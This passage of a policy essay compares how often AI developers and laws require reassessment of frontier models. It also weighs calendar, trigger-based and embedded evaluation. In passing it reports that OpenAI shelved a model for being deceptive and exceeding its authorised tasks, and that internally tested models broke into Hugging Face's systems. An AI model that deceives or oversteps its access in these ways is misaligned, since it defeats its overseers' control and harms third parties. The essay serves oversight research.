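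On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this more on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion was about a single model, while the statement to investors was about the direction of the company's research.

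These dates give a rough idea of the actual wait. If the crossing had happened by July 15, at least 118 days passed before Anthropic declared it, compared with an average of three months under a six-monthly schedule. If it happened later, the wait was shorter, and Anthropic may even have declared it early. More frequent assessments wouldn't necessarily have helped, because METR's own estimate of the speed-up in October ranged from 1.3 to 3, and no one could have distinguished 1.97 from 2 by testing again in a month. Anthropic has also acknowledged to investors that it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Much of the evidence comes from finished models, which reflect research done months before.

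### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets no fixed interval for reassessing models. OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI staff will use it. It also reassesses an existing model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as publishing the weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change means the earlier assessment no longer applies. An incremental update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable also triggers an assessment. These triggers cover most of the ways an old assessment can become outdated, but they all depend on OpenAI noticing the change.

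The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for regular evaluations without specifying how many months apart they should be. From the first version in 2024, the company planned to set the alarm at the level where a model might reach a dangerous ability before the next round of tests, which is an unusually sensible approach. As in the calculation of a safe interval, a longer gap between tests requires an earlier alarm. Before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds, Google DeepMind reviews the argument that the model is safe enough. In 2025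 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The first versions of all three companies' frameworks tied testing to growth in effective compute. The threshold was twofold growth for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind. If compute grows ninefold a year, those correspond to about 4, 8 and 10 months. The later versions described here dropped all three figures, perhaps partly because training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was far better at hacking than K3, although both had the same base. But a trigger based on growth made testing more frequent when progress sped up, which a limit of three to six months doesn't do.

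### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

Under the code, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. The developer also runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the model's life. It chooses these points and may define them by time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in the model's tools or users.

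At least every 12 months, the developer must assess whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. It must do this sooner if it has reason to think that either is no longer true. This is a review of the framework rather than a yearly test of the model, so in medical terms it is closer to a committee reviewing its guideline than to a doctor re-examining a patient.

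The rule on Model Reports is closer to a repeat visit. For each model, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, and must update the report if it finds reason to believe the explanation no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will be on the market within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one already judged acceptable.

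If a company releases a model every 38 days, as Anthropic has recently done, its models may seldom still be among its most capable when they reach the six-month limit. The first exception is also a little generous, because attackers can find new ways around the safeguards of an unchanged model, and then only the more general duty to update would apply.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk.

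The law also requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary is due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. This schedule doesn't set how often the developer must test its models. The developer must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

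California's SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish under it, so it can make a voluntary promise legally binding. This requirement doesn't cover everything a company publishes. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so a late Risk Report wouldn't necessarily be illegal.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including the yearly review of the framework, but companies will have only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois' SB 315 requires an independent audit every year, which neither New York's law nor California's does.

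| Policy or rule | Planned interval | Triggers | Assessor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; 30 days for some internal models | The company, with a yearly outside check of procedure | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | New frontier models; major changes in use; much more capable internal agents | The company | Voluntary |
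| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Regular", with no number | Reaching an alarm level; release or large internal use above certain thresholds | The company | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Framework every 12 months; reports on the most capable models every 6, with exceptions | Release; points the developer chooses; doubt about an earlier judgment | The company, usually with independent evaluators | Optional way to meet a binding law |
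| California, SB 53 | Framework every 12 months; summaries on internal use every 3, by default | New or substantially modified models; serious incidents | The company | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework every 12 months | Serious incidents, and releases much as in California | The company | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audit every 12 months | The calendar | An independent auditor | State legislation |

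A yearly review is far more frequent than a five-yearly heart check, but frontier AI can change much more between reviews. In 12 months, a company working at Anthropic's recent pace would release nine or ten sets of models, and an ability that doubles every four months would grow eightfold. The yearly requirements are therefore useful mainly for checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Catching a dangerous new ability depends on the assessments at release and on the triggers for reassessment that the company has chosen.

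### What happens after a bad result?

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers withholding it if they find signs of trouble, by choice or because a law requires it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic weakened this promise in 2026, when it rewrote the policy and removed the unconditional commitment. It reasoned that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

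Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Trust have to approve.

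GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. The argument is fair, but the change means that a high reading no longer automatically leads to treatment. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

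The EU code has the clearest rule of the laws and codes. A developer that has signed it should go ahead only if the developer itself judges the risks acceptable, and otherwise has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. California doesn't prohibit a release because of a test result. New York's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped the ban when they aligned the act with California's.

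The November threshold shows how gradual the response can be. When Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". Under its policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development more closely, pursue ambitious security research, test Claude's behaviour more systematically, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. It recommends that the whole industry take stricter measures at this point, including protecting model weights against well-resourced attackers, but doesn't commit to taking them alone.

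Three weeks later, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same announcement as a pause in general releases, which would be a different and more immediate restriction. The delay is modest, since six weeks allows a 1.3-fold gain in ability at a four-month doubling time, but it comes before training, when a developer can still act without withdrawing anything.

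According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and will wait 14 days before using a new model for research on improving later ones. That is short for an assessment, since METR needs one to two weeks or more just to measure a model's time horizon. Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days, which would leave time for a broader assessment and perhaps for some of the safeguards.

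OpenAI is a clearer case of a company acting on a bad result. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

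This was a costly decision, and it suggests that assessment before release can change what a company does. Outsiders know about it only because OpenAI and the press made it public, so they can't tell how often a poor result leads to a smaller response or none. Cancelling a release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

Doctors have a better idea of what their response will achieve. Gu and colleagues estimate that cholesterol drugs and blood pressure drugs each reduce cardiovascular events by 20% to 25%. The non-smoker in the worked example had a risk of 24.2% at 65. One drug would lower it to between 18% and 19%, and both together would lower it to between 14% and 15% if their effects multiply. His doctor can weigh that reduction against the side effects.

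No developer appears to have published a comparable figure for how much a safeguard reduces harm. The reduction depends partly on whether attackers who fail can switch to another model, which no test of a filter measures. Without an estimate, a developer whose model is over a risk threshold can add safeguards but can't tell whether they have brought the risk back below it.

Safeguards also work only when they are switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows more about them, so the lapse may have done no harm. But it lasted almost twice as long as the longest permitted gap between Risk Reports. The equivalent problem in medicine is poor adherence, which doctors check for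 by asking patients at repeat visits whether they are taking their tablets.

Developers could learn more about the effect of their responses by running the same tests before and after. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, as one would hope after OpenAI rejected its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for bad behaviour. But Gray Swan's published results don't include GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers can't tell from them how much the newer model improved.

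## Should reassessment follow the calendar, events or continuous monitoring?

Doctors use events as well as the calendar to decide when to reassess a patient. Bell and colleagues thought most low-risk people could wait several years for a reassessment, but made an exception for anyone with a clear reason to come back sooner, such as starting to smoke, a major change of diet or substantial weight gain.

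The Framingham equation gives an idea of how much such a change can matter. Suppose the non-smoker in the worked example takes up smoking just after his assessment at 55. His estimated risk goes from 15.3% to 27.4%, well past the 20% threshold, and his next visit is five years away. For a man who starts at 4%, the same change gives 7.6%. He is still far from needing treatment, but he has moved from a group in which 0.5% cross the threshold within eight years to one in which 9.1% do, so his next visit should be earlier. (The real risk of a new smoker presumably takes some time to catch up with the equation.)

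Reassessment after an event only works if the patient reports the event. Routine visits are worth keeping because the doctor may otherwise learn of it there. AI developers also combine scheduled reassessment with reassessment after events, in very different proportions. They could go further and have people or software monitor their systems continuously.

### The case for a fixed date

A scheduled assessment happens whether or not anyone has noticed a change. This is most valuable when the change is gradual or comes from outside the company, as when users slowly find better ways to get dangerous help from an old model. If assessors repeat the same tests, they can also compare results over time and see whether the developer fixed problems they found earlier.

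Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has met a fixed date, as when Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late in 2024. If a developer privately decides that a change is too small to need an assessment, there is no missed deadline for outsiders to identify. The problem is worse if the developer chooses each time whether to invite assessors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that developers may then ask for assessments mainly when they expect a good result.

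One objection to a fixed date is that findings go stale long before the next assessment. Another is that the developer knows when the assessors are coming, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that it could select which documents they see or influence how staff behave. This seems a bigger problem for reviews of working practices than for tests of a model, because a developer can tidy its records in a week but can't easily hide what a model is able to do. It could train the model on a familiar test, but a surprise visit wouldn't prevent that.

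Unannounced visits are the obvious way to stop developers preparing for an assessment, but completely random timing lengthens the wait between a system crossing a risk threshold and its next assessment. If assessments are evenly spaced six months apart, the average wait is three months. If they are equally likely to fall on any day and happen every six months on average, the average wait is six months, because some gaps are very long and a crossing is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. It is better to pick one random date in each half-year, which gives an average wait of 3.5 months, only about two weeks longer than with even spacing.

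Choosing assessment dates at random does not keep the results from going out of date. The developer could shorten the interval between assessments, but Anthropic tried a three-month interval and found that its teams were prioritizing frequent testing over thorough testing. The alternative is to add assessments when something changes.

### Triggers, and who has to notice them

If a system's risk changes only when its developer does something new, it makes sense to reassess it only then. Qualified assessors are scarce, and event-based reassessment uses their time where they are most likely to learn something. Assessors can also choose tests to suit the event, since a model that has just gained internet access needs different tests from one whose safeguards have failed.

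Charnock and colleagues list possible triggers for reassessment, including a large gain in ability, more computing power for each task, new tools, changes to AI agents' monitoring or permissions, and serious incidents. Many of these are visible only inside the company, so outside assessors would depend on it to recognise them and report them promptly. The two sides might also disagree about whether a change was important enough to require reassessment. Serious incidents are easier to recognise, but a reassessment that waits for one comes too late to prevent the harm it causes.

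The safety research organisation SaferAI makes a related objection in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 and since revised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and organises responsibility for them. One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

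One criterion is how often a company repeats its evaluations. To earn full marks, a framework must require new tests both after a set time and after a set increase in the computing power used for training, and justify the chosen frequency.

| Developer | Overall score | Score for evaluation frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% |
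| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% |
| Naver | 10% | 90% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% |

The median overall score was 18%. A framework that copied the best answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal just by borrowing from each other. (SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.)

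These scores measure what each company promises in one document. OpenAI's framework calls for an assessment of every new frontier model before release, so its 0% for frequency doesn't mean that it seldom tests its models. Naver, a South Korean company, scored well on frequency by promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from the framework whether Naver runs them. Anthropic's 100% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The current version no longer ties testing to computing power, so it would probably score lower.

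Google DeepMind's framework calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Stelling and colleagues object to this trigger because, by the time anyone notices a jump in capability, it may already be more than the company's safeguards can handle. They would prefer frequent tests at regular intervals.

This is a strong argument against relying on a judgment that a model has become "meaningfully" better, but a weaker one against triggers in general. A test before every release can catch a jump before customers have the model, whereas a six-monthly test may find it months later. An alarm set well below the dangerous level helps with jumps, and Google DeepMind sets one. It says it may lower the alarm or test more often if progress speeds up, but it doesn't publish the size of its safety margin. Kimi K3.1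 Pro's leap from 33% to 81% on a hacking test suggests that the margin would have to be large.

Developers can also choose triggers that require little judgment because they happen on a definite date, such as the release of new weights, the start of a large training run or the granting of internet access. Whether a model is "significantly more capable" is a matter of opinion, and the people who decide usually want to release the model.

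Some changes will still go unnoticed, so it helps to schedule regular assessments as well. Suppose a developer immediately recognises and assesses four out of every five changes that push a system past a threshold. With triggers alone, the developer never assesses the fifth. Adding a full assessment every six months means the fifth is assessed after three months on average, so the average delay across all five is about 18 days, compared with three months under the calendar alone.

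### Assessors who stay

Continuous monitoring can mean software that checks a system all the time, or people who have permanent access to it. Charnock and colleagues mainly discuss the second kind. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as employees do, and they usually work in its offices.

They argue that these assessments should be continuous because developers keep changing how they use their own models. Evaluators who stay don't have to negotiate access and learn the systems again each time. They can start investigating an incident the day it happens and check that a repair still works after the next change. Other industries already have something similar. In the United States, meat companies can't slaughter animals for human food without a federal inspector present, at least two resident inspectors work at each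 nuclear plant, and a bank regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks.

The first two embedded assessments of AI developers were much smaller. In March 2026, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to test part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about.

The second followed an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A small team from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the models had behaved. The team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to resolve questions and fill gaps in earlier drafts of the report. Even then, the evaluators couldn't question the model involved or look directly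 at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The pilots are good evidence that outsiders can find important things in a short time if they have enough access. They are weaker evidence on whether outsiders should stay permanently, since nobody has tried that yet. The overrun at OpenAI supports the more modest conclusion that assessors shouldn't have to leave on a fixed day if they haven't finished. Charnock and colleagues also discuss open-ended visits, and suggest agreeing beforehand on what would complete the work so that the visits don't drag on.

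Permanent access would take much more staff time than quarterly audits. The Anthropic pilot took three person-weeks, so repeating it every quarter would take 12 person-weeks a year. Keeping two people on site all year, as at a nuclear plant, would take about 100. Few organisations can do this work, and some of them also test models before release. If they moved those testers into one company's offices, they might learn more about that company but miss a dangerous model at another.

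The developer's staff, some of whom would otherwise be working on safety, would have to vet the evaluators, supervise their access and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits greatly outweigh these burdens, and suggest standard contracts and a single member of staff to coordinate each assessment. Their view seems plausible for a company as large as Anthropic or OpenAI, but is harder to justify for a small developer whose systems change slowly. They accept that periodic reviews may be enough in such cases, though they expect them to be uncommon.

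Independence may be a harder problem than cost. Evaluators who have lunch with the engineers every day may come to see the company's problems as the engineers do, or hope for a job there. Staff may also avoid saying certain things in front of the evaluators, or move the conversation to a channel the evaluators can't read. As a safeguard, Charnock and colleagues suggest having fellow evaluators who don't work at the company review the findings periodically. Rules could also restrict later employment, as American law does for some senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

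Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess. How auditors are paid matters more as access becomes more continuous, because a company that pays for two people to sit in its office all year is a much bigger client than one that pays for a three-week visit.

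Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would see it first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Regular reports help protect independence because outsiders can notice if the evaluators stop reporting or become too lenient.

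Continuous access for evaluators doesn't give the public continuous information if the reports are quarterly. The company may hear about a problem the same afternoon, but the public has to wait for the next report. For a problem that arises at a random point in the quarter, that wait averages about six weeks, plus the time it takes to write and check the report. METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report came out 113 days after the date that report covered, so a quarterly report would need a quicker process. For serious problems, Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to go to the board or a similar body, and to a government agency if nothing else works.

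Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised outside evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews only temporarily, where continuous assessment isn't yet possible. These reviews would be flexible in length, with extra ones after important events.

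### Matching the check to the thing it checks

Any single audit frequency would be wrong for most of what a company does. Brundage and colleagues propose combining all three designs. At regular intervals, auditors would examine in depth the things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions and whether its staff take safety seriously. They would do extra reviews after a release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that can change at any moment, such as a model's settings or how it responds to customers' programs.

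Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, reach a similar view starting from internal audit. An internal audit team checks how a company manages its risks. It reports to the board so that it doesn't have to answer to the managers whose work it checks. The company can employ the whole team, hire an outside firm, or combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists.

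They consider yearly reviews, reviews every three or six months, quick reviews when the need arises, and continuous auditing. Rather than choose one, they recommend different frequencies for different subjects. They rate how quickly a finding loses its value, along with how much each kind of check costs and disrupts:

| What the auditors check | How fast a finding loses value | Cost | Disruption to releases |
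|---|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities and safeguards | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Who makes decisions and who can overrule them | Slowly | Low | Low |

The checks that need repeating most often are also the most expensive and disruptive. A company should review its models about every quarter and its committees about once a year, but if it planned its audits by convenience, it would do the reverse. Gomez and colleagues point out that many developers already have outsiders test their models before release, so much of what frequent model checks would need is already in place.

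The audit plan itself can go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a plan fixed in January would predate three of that year's models. They describe two alternatives, updating a yearly plan periodically or revising it continuously as risks change.

Internal auditors already have passes and laptops, so they could do some of the more frequent checks without the security problems of bringing in outsiders. But they depend on the company for their jobs, and their findings may never be seen outside it. Internal auditors also seem to be rare. In the SaferAI study, seven of the twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's and Meta's, scored 0% for internal audit.

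The same reasoning applies to five claims a developer might make. The frequencies are rough judgments and would depend on how close the system was to a threshold.

| Claim | When to check it | When the finding lapses |
|---|---|---|
| "Our filters against biological weapons are on for every user." | Continuously, using software | Someone changes the settings or adds a new way to reach the model |
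| "Those filters stop nearly all attacks." | Every month, by attacking them | Attackers find a new method, or the developer adjusts the filters |
| "The model can't guide a novice through making a pathogen." | Before release, then every three months | The model gets new weights or tools, or testers find better elicitation methods |
| "Criminals couldn't steal the weights." | Every six months, and after any break-in | The company moves the weights or gives more people access to them |
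| "The safety committee can stop a release." | Every year | The committee's powers change, or managers ignore its decision |

The first claim is the simplest to check, and it can become false suddenly. Anthropic's filters were off for some contractors' conversations for eleven months. A program that sent a harmless test request through every route each day to confirm that the filter responded could have found this within a day. But it would have worked only if someone had remembered to include the contractors' route, because running a check more often doesn't extend it to routes that were left out.

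The third claim is nearly the reverse. Finding out how much a model helps a novice may take weeks and a group of volunteers, so nobody can measure it continuously. Under the proposal of Brundage and colleagues, the last finding stays valid only while certain conditions hold, and software can watch those conditions. If someone switches on internet access, for example, a program can record the change, mark the old finding as lapsed and notify the assessors, without having to determine whether the access makes the model dangerous.

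This would let developers identify some triggers from records instead of relying on judgment. A person would still have to notice others, such as the discovery of a new method of attack. A model whose finding has lapsed may be just as safe as before, but nobody knows until someone tests it again. If a developer changed its systems every week, many of its findings could be lapsed at any given time, and customers might learn to ignore the warning. The developer could avoid some of this by testing a range of conditions at the start, such as with and without internet access, so that an ordinary change didn't cancel the result.

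Someone also has to decide how customers may use the system until the reassessment is finished. If the filters fail, the developer could reasonably block access until they work again, but switching off a model because one member of the safety committee had resigned would be excessive. The more harm a false claim could do before the next check, the stronger the case for restricting the system until the assessors have finished.
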